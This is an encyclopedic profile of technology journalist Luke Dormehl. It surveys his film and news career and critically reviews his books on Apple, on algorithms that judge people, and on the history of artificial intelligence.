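# Luke Dormehl: technology journalist and author of "The Formula" and "Thinking Machines"

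## From documentary film to technology journalism and "The Apple Revolution"

Luke Dormehl is a British technology journalist, author and former documentary filmmaker. He has written three books on technology for general readers: *The Apple Revolution* (2012), a history of Apple; *The Formula* (2014), about companies and governments that use algorithms to judge people; and *Thinking Machines* (2016), a history of artificial intelligence. People interested in AI are most likely to come across him through the last two, or through one of the thousands of short news articles he wrote on the subject. The magazine Worth also describes him as a public speaker on the benefits and risks of AI, and as a stakeholder in a European Union project on the regulation of smart technologies.

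An algorithm is a series of exact steps for solving a problem, which computers now usually carry out. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Age of the Algorithm* compares it to a recipe. Artificial intelligence (AI) means both computer systems that do tasks thought to need human intelligence and the research field that builds them. Every AI program runs on algorithms, but most algorithms, such as long division, are not AI.

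### Documentary films

Dormehl worked in film before he wrote about technology. According to Penguin's author biography, *Luke Dormehl*, he directed several documentaries, the latest being *The Pantomime* (2009). The film, narrated by the actor Simon Callow, follows the turmoil behind the scenes of a small village pantomime, a comic musical play for families performed in Britain around Christmas. Penguin doesn't name the other films, and no reliable source describes Dormehl's education. Publishers write these biographies to sell books, so Penguin's is decent evidence that the films exist but not of their quality.

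In 2012, the same year as the Apple book, Dormehl published *A Journey Through Documentary Film*, a short guide to the form he had worked in, with the small British press Kamera Books. Its American distributor, Independent Publishers Group, dates it to October. The guide covers well-known documentaries one at a time, from *Nanook of the North* to *Exit Through the Gift Shop*. Each entry gives a synopsis, then notes on the film's production history, filmmaker, innovations, construction and main themes. Several of the films are famous for taking liberties with the facts. Robert Flaherty staged scenes in *Nanook*, Orson Welles built *F for Fake* around forgers and hoaxers, and viewers still argue over how much of *Exit Through the Gift Shop* is a prank.

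### Daily technology reporting

Dormehl's early magazine work had little to do with computers. Penguin lists *The Chap*, a humorous magazine about gentlemanly dress and manners; *SFX*, which covers science fiction; and *Fighting Spirit*, which covered wrestling. It also lists print and television interviews with Ian McKellen and the popular philosopher Alain de Botton, among others. Simon & Schuster's *Luke Dormehl*, a biography written after *Thinking Machines*, still describes him as a regular contributor to *SFX* and lists an anthology of robot and AI short stories under his name.

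Publishers Weekly introduced Dormehl in its review of *The Formula* as a technology writer for Fast Company, an American business magazine. Little Atoms, in the notes to podcast episode *448*, also lists Wired, The Observer, The Sunday Times, Politico, the film magazine Empire and the Apple news site Cult of Mac. Penguin Random House's *Luke Dormehl* adds Consumer Reports and The L.A. Times. Neither list gives dates or job titles, so it is hard to tell a regular post from a single commissioned article. Cult of Mac and the consumer technology site Digital Trends are exceptions, because both keep enormous archives under his name.

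Dormehl's Cult of Mac archive runs to more than 300 pages of 25 items each, or over 7,500 pieces. The items from November 2014 are fairly typical. In one, Dormehl reported that Apple was about to open a research laboratory at 90 Hills Road, Cambridge. In another, he relayed a market research firm's estimate that the iPhone 6 had made up 68% of American iPhone sales in its first 30 days, compared with 23 or 24% for the larger iPhone 6 Plus. He also covered a coffee maker that owners could program from their phones and a California woman's lawsuit over text messages that went missing after she swapped her iPhone for a Samsung. Most of these items are a few paragraphs long and start from another outlet's story or a company's statement. The archive also includes some opinion and the occasional longer interview, such as one with a group of Pixar employees who had started a games company.

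Dormehl also wrote longer pieces elsewhere in the same period. On 27 November 2014, Slate reprinted his *Algorithms Are Great and All, but They Can Also Ruin Your Life* from Wired. It is an extract from *The Formula* about a Massachusetts driver who lost his licence. His Guardian article from that year, quoted on the blog Afflictor, described a Facebook facial recognition system built to judge whether two photographs show the same person, whatever the lighting and camera angle. Dormehl reported that people get this right 97.53% of the time and that Facebook's system was almost as accurate. The article is more substantial than the Apple items because it explains the task, gives a human score to compare with the machine's, and shows why the result matters.

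Dormehl covered "Cool Tech" at Digital Trends, where his profile lists 3,212 articles that he wrote or co-wrote. Together with his Cult of Mac archive, that makes more than 10,000 pieces. He often wrote about AI, alongside subjects such as inflatable electric bikes, a bird-like robot with talons, and pigs that learned to play video games. His AI stories include pieces on a Chinese system that fills in missing parts of photographs, including faces; a Facebook program that discards some of what it has learned; the contest between deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI) and the software meant to detect them; and whether to let algorithms design buildings.

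The format rewards novelty, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. According to the summary of one article, apparently from early 2021, AI was not yet smart enough to play a simple game of hide-and-seek, but OpenAI had shown simulated agents learning a version of the game in September 2019. Still, covering the field at this rate for years exposed Dormehl to a very large number of research results, more than most people who write popular books on AI could claim to have seen, though the number alone doesn't show how deeply he went into any of them.

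The newest Digital Trends articles on Dormehl's profile are about the engineering behind the Tokyo Olympics, held in summer 2021, and regular Cult of Mac news stops towards the end of that year. The latest new article that can be dated is from late October 2024, when Dormehl, back at Cult of Mac, complained that Apple had released a new iMac and left the charging port on the underside of its mouse. The gap, which no source explains, means that nearly all of this daily AI coverage came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

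Other late entries at Cult of Mac belong to the series "Today in Apple history", short items published on the anniversaries of events. Dormehl's autumn entries include ones that cover the first broadcast of the "Think Different" advertisement on 28 September 1997 and the launch of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, on 4 October 2011. He treats Siri as a groundbreaking example of AI and points out that Apple had imagined such an assistant in the 1980s and predicted its arrival to within about a month. Much of this material overlaps with his first book on technology.

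### "The Apple Revolution" (2012)

*The Apple Revolution* came out the year after Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs died, when bookshops were already full of Jobs biographies. Dormehl was anxious to distinguish his book from them. According to a book review in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, he insists in the preface that he is offering a thesis, which is that the 1960s counterculture gave Apple an identity that other companies lack. "Counterculture" here means the young Americans who rejected corporate and military values, some by joining communes and taking psychedelic drugs, others through political protest. The "crazy ones" of the subtitle come from Apple's "Think Different" advertisement, which celebrated misfits and rebels.

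Dormehl's argument starts in the 1960s, when computers belonged to large companies, universities and the armed forces. Many student radicals disliked computers for that reason, but others wanted to take them from those institutions and use them for protest and communication. MacSurfer, in the fullest review of *The Apple Revolution*, credits Dormehl with a good account of how two camps, which he calls the "hippy progressive capitalists" and the "New Lefties", mixed and spurred each other on. The New Lefties were more purist and less practical. People in the two camps read books such as Ted Nelson's *Computer Lib/Dream Machines*, a manifesto for putting computing in the hands of ordinary people, and met at groups such as the Homebrew Computer Club, whose Californian hobbyists built their own machines. In Dormehl's account, the computer then passed from the military and the universities to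 consumers, and Apple did more than any other company to sell it to them.

The episode that best supports the thesis comes from Homebrew. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computer, planned to give its blueprints away to other members. Jobs persuaded him to build a business on the design instead. The story ties Apple's first product directly to a culture of free sharing, but a sceptic could use it just as easily, because the company begins when one founder talks the other out of that culture.

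Other episodes mainly add atmosphere. The publisher's description of *The Apple Revolution* mentions engineers who held their meetings lying down in a cardboard geodesic dome (a rounded shelter of linked triangles, popular on communes) at Stanford University. Dormehl also tells of Paul Lutus, who left his work for NASA to live in a cabin in Oregon, and who wrote Apple Writer, an early word processor. Lutus fits the thesis rather well because he dropped out of a government programme and then earned a living from a personal computer, but one programmer's choices may not be good evidence about the company that sold his software.

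The connection gets harder to make as the company grows. MacSurfer's reviewer gives an example from near the end of the story, where the voice actor in the first iPad commercial turns out to have once belonged to a theatre group named after the Diggers, religious radicals of the 17th century. This tells us almost nothing about how Apple designs, prices or controls its products. The reviewer thought most of the later attempts at a link backfired because they drew attention to the gap between the early enthusiasts' ideals and Apple's secrecy and tight control. Dormehl seems to have seen the tension himself, since he opens the book with the artist Ron English, who made a guerrilla version of the "Think Different" advertisement featuring the murderer and cult leader Charles Manson.

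None of the three reviewers was fully persuaded. The National's reviewer found *The Apple Revolution* a readable account of the birth of home computers, but one that differed little from the Jobs biographies and sustained its thesis mainly through chapter-opening quotations from figures such as Timothy Leary and Hunter S. Thompson. The reviewer wanted to know why Jobs had dropped his hippie idealism so quickly, and was not convinced that Apple differs in kind from other big corporations. Library Journal's reviewer liked the argument better but thought it came late, with the cultural analysis working in the final chapters after hundreds of pages of stories that earlier authors had told more fully. The reviewer recommended the book mostly to readers new to the Apple story.

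Reviewers disagreed about the chapter on Pixar, the animation studio that Jobs owned. Library Journal's reviewer considered it a detour, while MacSurfer's found Ed Catmull and Alvy Ray Smith's long struggle to build machines powerful enough to animate a feature film among the book's less familiar and more fascinating parts. MacSurfer's reviewer also liked the early chapters, which go back before the hobbyists to the first entrepreneurs of what became Silicon Valley and their radio components and safer chicken coops.

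That reviewer found the book's proportions odd, since Lutus's move to Oregon gets as much space as the entire terms of two Apple chief executives, Michael Spindler and Gil Amelio. (Both men appear repeatedly in the later anniversary series.) The reviewer also objected that Dormehl treats *Tron*, the 1982 Disney film, as entirely computer-animated, though computers produced only a few minutes of it, and that several anecdotes make more sense in the versions on folklore.org, a website of recollections about the making of the Macintosh. But most of the stories agree with other sources, and Dormehl properly credits John Sculley and Alan Kay for the Knowledge Navigator, a film in which Apple imagined a voice-controlled tablet decades before it sold one. MacSurfer concluded that the book has plenty of good insider stories but too little context or analysis to be a cultural history.

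Three reviews are a small sample, and none is a historian's assessment, but they agree on the main point, which is fair. Dormehl's argument depends first on the claim that people shaped by the counterculture helped to create the personal computer and Apple with it. It also depends on the claim that this origin still made Apple a different sort of company in 2010, when, according to Penguin's summary of *The Apple Revolution*, it overtook Microsoft as the most valuable technology company in the world. The Homebrew material supports the first claim well enough, but much of the evidence for the second is advertising, which shows how Apple wanted to be seen.

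The first claim was not new either. John Markoff, a technology reporter, had made it in *What the Dormouse Said* (2005). Markoff starts in 1945 with Vannevar Bush's imagined "memex", a desk-sized machine for storing and linking documents, and follows the idea through Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse, and the Xerox PARC laboratory. He describes this research, much of which had roots in wartime defence work, alongside the cooperatives, bookshops and psychedelic drugs of the same few towns south of San Francisco. He also covers the early quarrel over whether software and designs should be free or for sale.

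Markoff had the easier case to make because he wrote about a short period and a small area. Some of the same people took part in both the research and the counterculture, so he could show the link through them. Dormehl followed a single company for more than three decades, long after most of those people had left. His book has more on Apple, Pixar and NeXT, the computer company Jobs ran between his two periods at Apple. Markoff's is probably the better starting point for the origins of personal computing in the counterculture.

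## "The Formula" (2014): what happens when algorithms judge people

Dormehl's second book on technology, *The Formula: How Algorithms Solve All Our Problems … and Create More*, is broader and more sceptical than his first, which was about Apple. Penguin dates the British release to 3 April 2014, and Penguin Random House dates the American one to 4 November. Dormehl is interested in the people who build and sell algorithms, and in a belief he thinks they share, that the right algorithm can solve any problem. He warns in the introduction that the book is neither a computer science textbook nor a history of algorithms.

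Dormehl illustrates the belief with a story from Bill Tancer's *Click* (2009), a book about online behaviour. Tancer heard a psychologist on the radio explain a formula for the most depressing week of the year, which came out as the third week of January because of broken resolutions, Christmas debts and bad weather. Tancer was unconvinced because he thought he had a better formula. In Dormehl's telling, he never questioned whether a formula could identify such a week.

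Dormehl calls this way of thinking and the products that come out of it "the Formula", capitalized to mark it as an ideology. He doesn't think it is new. The American writer Lewis Mumford described a "will-to-order" in the 1930s, and IQ tests had long reduced intelligence to a single number. According to Dormehl, the scale has changed. Engineers and companies now measure people's health, relationships, tastes and conduct, and use the numbers to predict what those people will do next.

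### From self-measurement to film scripts

The first chapter opens with Larry Smarr, a physicist and supercomputing expert who moved to California in 2000, felt unfit beside his new neighbours and began to weigh himself every day. He added exercise, diet, heart rate, blood tests and laboratory analysis of his stool, until he was tracking 150 variables. His level of a blood protein that rises with inflammation should have been below 1, but it rose from 5 to 10 to 15. A doctor told him to come back when something was actually wrong. Several weeks later he had severe abdominal pain, and the doctor diagnosed diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. Smarr kept measuring, and his level of lactoferrin, which white blood cells release when they attack an infection, should have been under 7 but reached 900 by May 2011. From the readings and the medical literature he concluded that he had Crohn's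 disease, a chronic disease of the gut.

Dormehl clearly admires this. The numbers contained a warning that the doctor ignored, and Dormehl suggests that people who track themselves are taking back some control over their own data. But he also notes that Smarr's routine cost between $5,000 and $10,000 a year and that few people could make sense of the results. Another self-tracker, "Angela", thought she had her dream job until an app that asked for her mood several times a day gave her a low score at work, and she resigned. Dormehl uses such cases to ask whether people who measure everything still recognise any part of themselves that they can't measure.

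Smarr and Angela chose to study themselves, but the same chapter also describes software that analysed people who phoned a call centre. Made by the Chicago company Mattersight, it used the way callers spoke, including whether they said "um", to assign them to one of six personality types, then put them through to an agent of a similar type. According to Mattersight, matched calls lasted five minutes on average and resolved 92% of problems, while mismatched calls lasted ten minutes and resolved 47%. Dormehl does not question these figures, although they come from the company that sold the software.

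The second chapter, on love, covers dating sites and, according to Library Journal's reviewer, attempts to predict celebrity divorces. Fortune's *eHarmony's algorithm of love* (2010) describes how a large dating site worked in those years. eHarmony's technology chief, Joseph Essas, compared the job to recommending films, except that the film also has to like you. The company had gone from analysing a few dozen variables for each user to hundreds, including how long people spent on the site and how quickly they answered an email about a match. It used this behaviour to predict how they would respond to the next person it proposed.

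This is a smaller prediction than most customers want. A company can record a reply within days, but it would have to wait decades to find out whether a marriage was happy, so it may well get better at predicting replies while advertising happy marriages. Dormehl also includes a more basic objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Kirkus mentions in its review, that you are in love because you can't help it. If you had picked your partner for a high score, you would have a reason to leave when someone with a higher one came along.

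The third chapter covers law, and its most memorable case is that of John Gass, a Massachusetts driver. The state's Registry of Motor Vehicles was running facial recognition software over millions of licence photographs to find people with false identities. In April 2011 the software flagged Gass because he looked like another driver, and an automated letter told him to stop driving immediately. He learned the reason only after several phone calls and a hearing. Dormehl reports that the registry considered it the individual's "burden" to clear up any mistake, and thought that protecting the public outweighed the inconvenience to a few. The software measured only resemblance, but the registry had set up a process that took away licences on that basis before anyone had checked.

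In another of Dormehl's cases, a new computer system in California ended the benefits of thousands of poor elderly and disabled people in 2007. Many found out only when medical bills arrived. Dormehl calls this a glitch, but he also explains that the old system had sent people a letter, while the designers of the new one had it cut people off without notice unless they logged in to prevent it. The case is therefore a better example of a bad decision than of a software error.

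He is most sceptical about searching personal data for terrorists. Amazon can predict purchases because people buy things constantly and in regular patterns, whereas terrorist plots are rare and have little in common. To see why rarity matters, suppose there are ten plotters among 100 million passengers, and a program wrongly flags only one innocent passenger in a thousand. Even if it catches all ten plotters, it will also flag about 100,000 innocent people, or 10,000 for every plotter. Dormehl reports that, in reality, about 1,500 air travellers a week were wrongly flagged, and officials detained one airline pilot 80 times in a year. He sides with the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wanted human investigators to direct the computers, not the other way round.

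The fourth chapter is about art. Booklist's reviewer mentions a company in the book that predicts how profitable a film will be before filming starts. The Irish Times' *Hollywood’s best friend at the box office just might be an algorithm* describes a business of this kind, Epagogix, which feeds the elements of a script into a neural network, a program of simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. How much each element counts depends on the others. The studio gets a forecast and suggestions for improving the script. Unnamed studio executives told Malcolm Gladwell of The New Yorker that the analysis was often eerily accurate, but this is weak evidence without a full list of the failed forecasts.

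A studio could save a lot of money by dropping a bad script early. But a network trained on past films can only learn what has sold before, so using it may make new scripts more like old hits. Dormehl expected algorithms to increasingly influence what films and music are like, a subject he returned to in his next book.

### The argument about neutrality

Dormehl saves most of his argument for the conclusion. According to Library Journal's reviewer, he decides that people should not hand everything over to algorithms, at least for now. Michael Veale, a University College London researcher who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics in March 2015, was most interested in how companies such as Google gain from presenting their algorithms as neutral. A search engine moves some businesses up the page and others down, and the owners of those that drop have less to complain about if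 they believe the order is simply a mathematical result.

In *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* (2014), Rob Kitchin, a geographer at Maynooth University in Ireland, gives an example of what is wrong with that belief. The 2008 financial crash left the country with many empty or unfinished housing developments, known as ghost estates. To count them by computer, someone first has to define them. Kitchin defined a ghost estate as ten or more houses with over half of them vacant or under construction. He could have chosen five houses or twenty, or a threshold of 20%. A computer would apply any of these rules consistently, but each would give a different total.

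Dormehl argues that the designers of a system build in their own values, or their clients', when they choose what information to put in, what the program should look for and how sure it must be before it acts. The Massachusetts registry, for instance, had in effect to decide how many honest drivers it was willing to stop to catch one fraudster. The program then applies the same rule to everyone, which looks neutral, but the values behind the rule still affect who loses a licence. Danielle Citron, a law professor whom Dormehl interviewed, thinks people miss this because they are so afraid of human bias that they trust computers too much.

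Designers' choices don't explain all of Dormehl's examples. Latanya Sweeney, a Black researcher at Harvard, noticed that Google showed her advertisements asking whether she had ever been arrested, which her white colleagues did not see. Her study found that the system linked such advertisements to names more common among Black people. This could have happened without anyone at Google intending it, and Dormehl thinks it more likely that the software had picked up an association already widespread in society. Bias can therefore enter through the data as well as through the design. The company is still responsible for deciding to learn from that data, even though it may not have chosen the result.

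One could also reply that people aren't neutral either, and Dormehl lets Vivienne Ming make this case. She was chief scientist at Gild, a recruitment company that used tens of thousands of data points to find talented programmers. One of its finds was Jade Dominguez, a 26-year-old college dropout who had taught himself to program while living on credit cards. Ming believed that human recruiters were heavily influenced by looks and would have passed over people like him. Dormehl's best answer, which comes elsewhere in the book, is that a prejudiced person can harm only a limited number of people, while an algorithm can affect vastly more.

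This seems right, but scale can also help, because one program is easier to test and correct than thousands of recruiters. Someone has to be able to examine the program, though. Veale points out that even programmers often can't interpret how their own systems reach a decision, and asks how the public could then judge them.

### What the reviewers thought

Veale liked the book's portraits of the people behind the systems and recommended it to newcomers. He found the short profiles messy at times but thought this suited a messy field. He was less happy that the real argument appeared suddenly in the final pages, with no room to develop. He also wanted Dormehl to compare the people he had met. Most were engineers, and Veale suspected many were repeating mistakes that social scientists and statisticians had already learned to avoid.

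He added that specialists would find the technical explanations "a little problematic". One small example is in the story about Smarr, where Dormehl misnames C-reactive protein, an inflammation marker, as "complex reactive proteins".

*Review of The Formula* (2014), on the blog The View from the Blue House, is more critical of the book's depth. The blog is Kitchin's, as he confirms on his website's *Reviews* page. He found the book engaging and better balanced than some of its rivals, but complained that it never explains in detail what algorithms are, how programmers turn them into code or how they developed. He also wanted much more on social sorting, the use of data to divide people into groups that are then treated differently. He thought Dormehl raises good questions but skims over them, borrowing a point or two from a famous theorist in passing. Choice's reviewer, Susan Frey, instead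 praised Dormehl's considerable knowledge of philosophy and history.

Dormehl had said in advance that he wasn't writing a history or a textbook, so Kitchin is partly faulting him there for something he didn't set out to do. The complaint about social sorting is more serious. Gass, Sweeney and the callers at Mattersight were all sorted by a system, and a longer account of who does the sorting and who benefits would have tied the four chapters together.

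Reviewers also disagreed about whether Dormehl favoured algorithms. Kirkus called him "a good-sider", someone who mostly sees the benefits, while getAbstract thought he spoke neither for nor against them. The first chapter gives Kirkus some support, since it is friendly to Smarr and easy on Mattersight. But the extract on law is almost entirely about harm, and in the introduction Dormehl criticises other technology writers for being too utopian. getAbstract is closer to the truth about his view of particular tools, which he judges case by case, but he rejects the claim that they are objective.

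### Predictive policing after the book

Kirkus listed predictive policing among the useful algorithms in *The Formula*, provided that someone supervised it closely enough to prevent discrimination. The idea was still fairly new. In a 2009 paper, the psychologist Colleen McCue and the Los Angeles police chief Charlie Beck had proposed that police copy the way Walmart and Amazon used data to anticipate their customers. Vendors sold predictive policing software as objective. By 2017 about a third of large American police agencies were using it, according to a government-funded report cited in The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020).

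Dormehl returned to the subject in 2020 with *A literal minority report*, an article for Digital Trends. By then he thought predictive policing had clearly not worked. He distinguishes systems that forecast where crime will happen from those that forecast who will be involved. Chicago's "heat list" was the second kind, and in 2013 it led a police commander to the home of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old whom an algorithm had flagged as a risk for gun violence.

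Systems that predict where crime will happen can fall into what researchers call a runaway feedback loop. If two districts have the same amount of crime but one has more police patrols, officers will record more offences there. The program treats those records as a sign of more crime and recommends more patrols, which produce more records. The loop can continue whatever the true crime rate is, even if the programmer isn't prejudiced.

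Los Angeles dropped PredPol, its program for predicting where property crimes would happen, in spring 2020. The police chief blamed the cost, though *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* also points to years of local resistance and national criticism over racial bias. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021. Predictive policing may have declined less than it seems. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told Dormehl that police departments had learned to rename what they were doing once the term became toxic.

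Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Chicago's list, as Dormehl describes it, comes close to what the Act bans. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of a suspect that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban also generally doesn't cover software that predicts where crimes will happen, so a European police force could still buy a system with the feedback problem Dormehl described.

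## "Thinking Machines" (2016): the history of AI, work and creativity

Dormehl's third book on technology, *Thinking Machines: The Inside Story of Artificial Intelligence and Our Race to Build the Future*, came out in Britain on 11 August 2016, sixty years after AI became a research field under that name. Penguin Random House published the American edition on 7 March 2017 with the subtitle *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence and Where It's Taking Us Next*. Dormehl told Simon Cocking of Irish Tech News that he wanted to give casual readers a "jumping on" point. He said he stopped adding material early in 2016, which was more than a year before Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots.

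The book has eight chapters, listed with page numbers in a library record of the American edition. "Whatever Happened to Good Old-Fashioned AI?" and "Another Way to Build AI" cover the history in 56 pages, under a quarter of the book. "Intelligence Is All Around Us" is about smart devices, and "How May I Serve You?" is about digital assistants. The next two are "How AI Put Our Jobs in Jeopardy" and "Can AI Be Creative?", and the last two cover mind uploading, machine rights and risk.

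### From the World's Fair to neural networks

Dormehl begins at the 1964 World's Fair in New York, where IBM had built an egg-shaped pavilion the size of a blimp to get the public excited about computers. Visitors wrote a date on a card, and a machine read the handwriting and printed a New York Times headline from that day. On the first day, someone wrote a future date, and the card gave the number of days until then. A puppet show had Sherlock Holmes solving a case by computer logic. Another display translated between Russian and English using a mainframe 114 miles away.

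Dormehl uses the scene to compare two forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a political scientist and one of the founders of AI, had said it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. Dormehl calls that "hopelessly off", but he thinks IBM was right, because all three of its wonders are now commonplace. Translation is a fair match, but he treats the headline machine as a forerunner of the internet, and the puppets as a forerunner of facial recognition and medical diagnosis. Those links are so loose that almost any exhibit from 1964 could count as a correct forecast.

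He then goes back to 1945 and ENIAC, a 30-ton American computer that newspapers called "the giant brain", and to three men who laid the groundwork for AI. John von Neumann helped establish the idea of storing a program in the computer's memory. Alan Turing explained how a single machine could do the work of many by reading different instructions from a tape. Claude Shannon founded information theory.

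This part is lively but not always reliable. Dormehl writes that during the Second World War von Neumann worked out how high above the ground the hydrogen bomb should explode. Von Neumann's calculations were for the atomic bomb, and nobody had a hydrogen bomb until the 1950s. Dormehl also says that cognitive psychologists started behaviourism, the school that studied only observable behaviour, around the end of the war. Behaviourism was decades older, and cognitive psychology was largely a revolt against it. This is the more serious mistake in a history of AI, because the field's founders wanted to program reasoning and memory, which strict behaviourists thought science should not study.

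In June 1956 a few dozen scientists and mathematicians met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire to discuss machines that could think. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Grace Solomonoff, the widow of one participant, who recalled that the group could not agree on what the subject was or what to call it. Booklist's reviewer, retelling Dormehl's account, writes that the participants claimed to need only one summer to prove the worth of thinking computers.

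For the next three decades most of the money and prestige went to symbolic AI, the "good old-fashioned" kind in Dormehl's chapter title. Programmers wrote explicit rules for handling symbols, and the machine followed them. Dormehl quotes Steven Pinker's summary of those years, that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard." Chess suits this method because people can state its rules exactly and score each position, so a fast enough computer can search through the possible moves. Recognising a face is harder to program this way because nobody can write down the rules they use to do it.

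The other way to build AI was to let a machine learn from examples. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University built the perceptron, an early neural network. Each unit multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. When the answer is wrong, the learning rule changes the weights slightly. Rosenblatt predicted that such machines would one day recognise speech and translate languages. In *How we'll end up merging with our technology*, a review for The New York Times, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2017) recalls visiting Rosenblatt in 1962, aged 14, and seeing a machine that could do neither.

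A single unit can't correctly control a stairwell lamp that has a switch at each end and should be on only when exactly one switch is up. Suppose the switches have weights *a* and *b*, and the unit has threshold *t*. With both switches down, the total is 0 and the lamp must be off, so *t* must be greater than 0. With only one switch up, the lamp must be on, so *a* and *b* must each be at least *t*. But then with both up, the total is at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, so the lamp comes on when it should be off. The lecture slides *Limitations & Breakthroughs* give the same proof in algebra.

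A second layer solves the problem. One unit turns on if at least one switch is up, and another turns on only if both are up. A final unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and lights the lamp if the result is 1.

| Switches up | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Result | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | Off |

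In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about such limits. The lamp is the smallest case of the parity problem, which is to determine whether an odd or even number of inputs are on. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of an online course, gives their theorem that solving this problem requires at least one of the perceptron's detectors to take in every input, however many there are. For an image of 1,000 dots, at least one detector would have to cover the entire image, which defeats the purpose of combining many small observations. Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron can't determine whether a figure is in one piece. Kurzweil writes that people do this easily, although the cover of *Perceptrons* shows two spirals that most people can't tell apart without tracing the lines.

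Funding for neural networks collapsed, and Rosenblatt died in 1971 without having answered the critique. Kurzweil remembers him saying in 1962 that the solution was to stack perceptrons in layers, which the theorem did not rule out. Besides the mathematics, the collapse owed something to supporters of symbolic AI, who already controlled much of the field and had an interest in treating the matter as closed. There was also no practical way to train stacked perceptrons, because Rosenblatt's rule could find the right weights for only one layer.

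In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and others revived the field and popularised backpropagation, a method that works backwards from the error in the final answer to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts them all slightly. Much faster computers and far more data later turned this into deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Cade Metz tells the researchers' story in *Genius Makers*.

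Dormehl has the right outline, and Kurzweil credits him with catching details that many historians miss, such as Rosenblatt's uncanny confidence. He may have been less clear about the difference between the two kinds of AI. Kirkus Reviews (2016) gave IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an example of deep learning, and the blog Doubt the Experts also took it for a neural network. Watson actually combined many separate language-processing programs and used statistics to choose among their answers. It is hard to tell from the reviews whether the mistake was Dormehl's or the reviewers'.

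### Digital assistants and the people behind the data

The chapter on digital assistants covers a subject Dormehl knew well from writing about Apple. In a review for HRZone, a British website for personnel managers, deputy editor Shonette Laffy mentions Siri, the meeting scheduler Amy and Clippy, the unpopular paperclip in Microsoft Word. Dormehl predicted in a talk to the design agency AKQA that large collections of personal data would make assistants much more personalised, according to the agency's report, *The creation of Thinking Machines*.

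Dormehl also asked who should be paid for data. *Is the rule of the robots coming?*, a review in The Irish Catholic, picks out his example of Hanna Lützen, who translated the Harry Potter books into Danish. Google used her work to improve its English-Danish translation and paid her nothing. He argues that if data is the oil of the digital economy, "we need to put a proper valuation on it". His argument has aged well, since many authors now make the same complaint about the companies that trained chatbots on their books. The example also complicates his optimism about work, because Lützen was helping to train a competitor.

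### Will there be enough jobs?

Dormehl expects AI to be "an overall net positive for humanity" in employment, barring some catastrophe. His book followed a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of American jobs were at risk from automation within about two decades. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations by how easily computers could take them over, but did not predict that employers would dismiss everyone in them.

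In *A reason to be optimistic about future jobs*, a 2016 article for HRZone, Dormehl accepts that many jobs will disappear, but objects that the estimate of nearly half assumes people will be doing the same work in 2036 as in 2016. He was not very careful with the timescale himself. He joked that machines would have taken nearly half of existing jobs by the time Apple was preparing the iPhone 15, which it released in 2023, and AKQA reports that he gave the period as ten years. According to AKQA, he also said that opportunities for people would expand at the same rate, though nobody could have known that.

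Part of his case is that more than 1,500 new official job categories had appeared since 1990, from database administrator to "Snapchat influencer". That number doesn't measure how many people hold such jobs or what they earn. He admits that some new work, such as interpreting trending search terms for Twitter, paid badly because so many people around the world could do it.

His better example is the bank teller, which he takes from the MIT economist David Autor. Between 1995 and 2010 the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 100,000 to 400,000, yet banks employed 50,000 more tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and credit cards. Dormehl slightly overstates this, because in Autor's paper the increase took place over the thirty years from 1980, and tellers became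 a smaller share of the workforce. Their numbers have also fallen since 2010, so the machines may have only delayed the loss of these jobs.

Kurzweil's review extends the historical argument to the whole American workforce. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900 and 2% in 2015, while the share in factories fell from over 20% to 8.7%. Over the same period, the workforce grew from 24 million, or 31% of the population, to 142 million, or 44%. Kurzweil concludes that people invented several new jobs for every one that disappeared. But the population also roughly quadrupled. If the working share had stayed at 31%, there would still have been about 100 million workers in 2015, so population growth alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase. Still, mechanisation on a vast scale did not leave most people idle.

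When machines took over farm work, people found other jobs because there were still tasks that machines couldn't do, and growing wealth created demand for them. The economist Daniel Susskind argues in *A World Without Work* (2020) that this time is different. UnHerd describes his picture of the economy as a ball pit, in which blue balls are tasks that people do best and red balls are tasks that machines do best. For most of history nearly all the balls were blue, but more and more are turning red. New industries will add balls, but these are not guaranteed to be blue. If a machine can learn a new task as quickly and cheaply as a person can, that task may not create a job.

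This is a serious problem for Dormehl because he advises people to specialise in whatever machines do badly. He borrows a distinction from the legal writer Richard Susskind, Daniel's father, between standard legal work, such as drafting routine contracts, and "bespoke" work for a particular client. Dormehl thought that software could do the first, but that people would have to form arguments and strategies, probably with AI's help. Chatbots now draft legal arguments too. Lawyers still have to check them, and clients may want a person to be responsible, but less legal work is safe from automation than in 2016.

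A review on the blog Doubt the Experts calls the employment chapter the least satisfactory in the book. According to the review, Dormehl imagines people earning a living by writing code or selling crafts online, but never explains how everyone else would get through the change. Laffy was more sympathetic, citing Dormehl's point that many of the lost jobs would be unpleasant or unhealthy manufacturing jobs. But losing a bad job is an improvement only if there is a better one to go to, so this point does not answer the review's objection.

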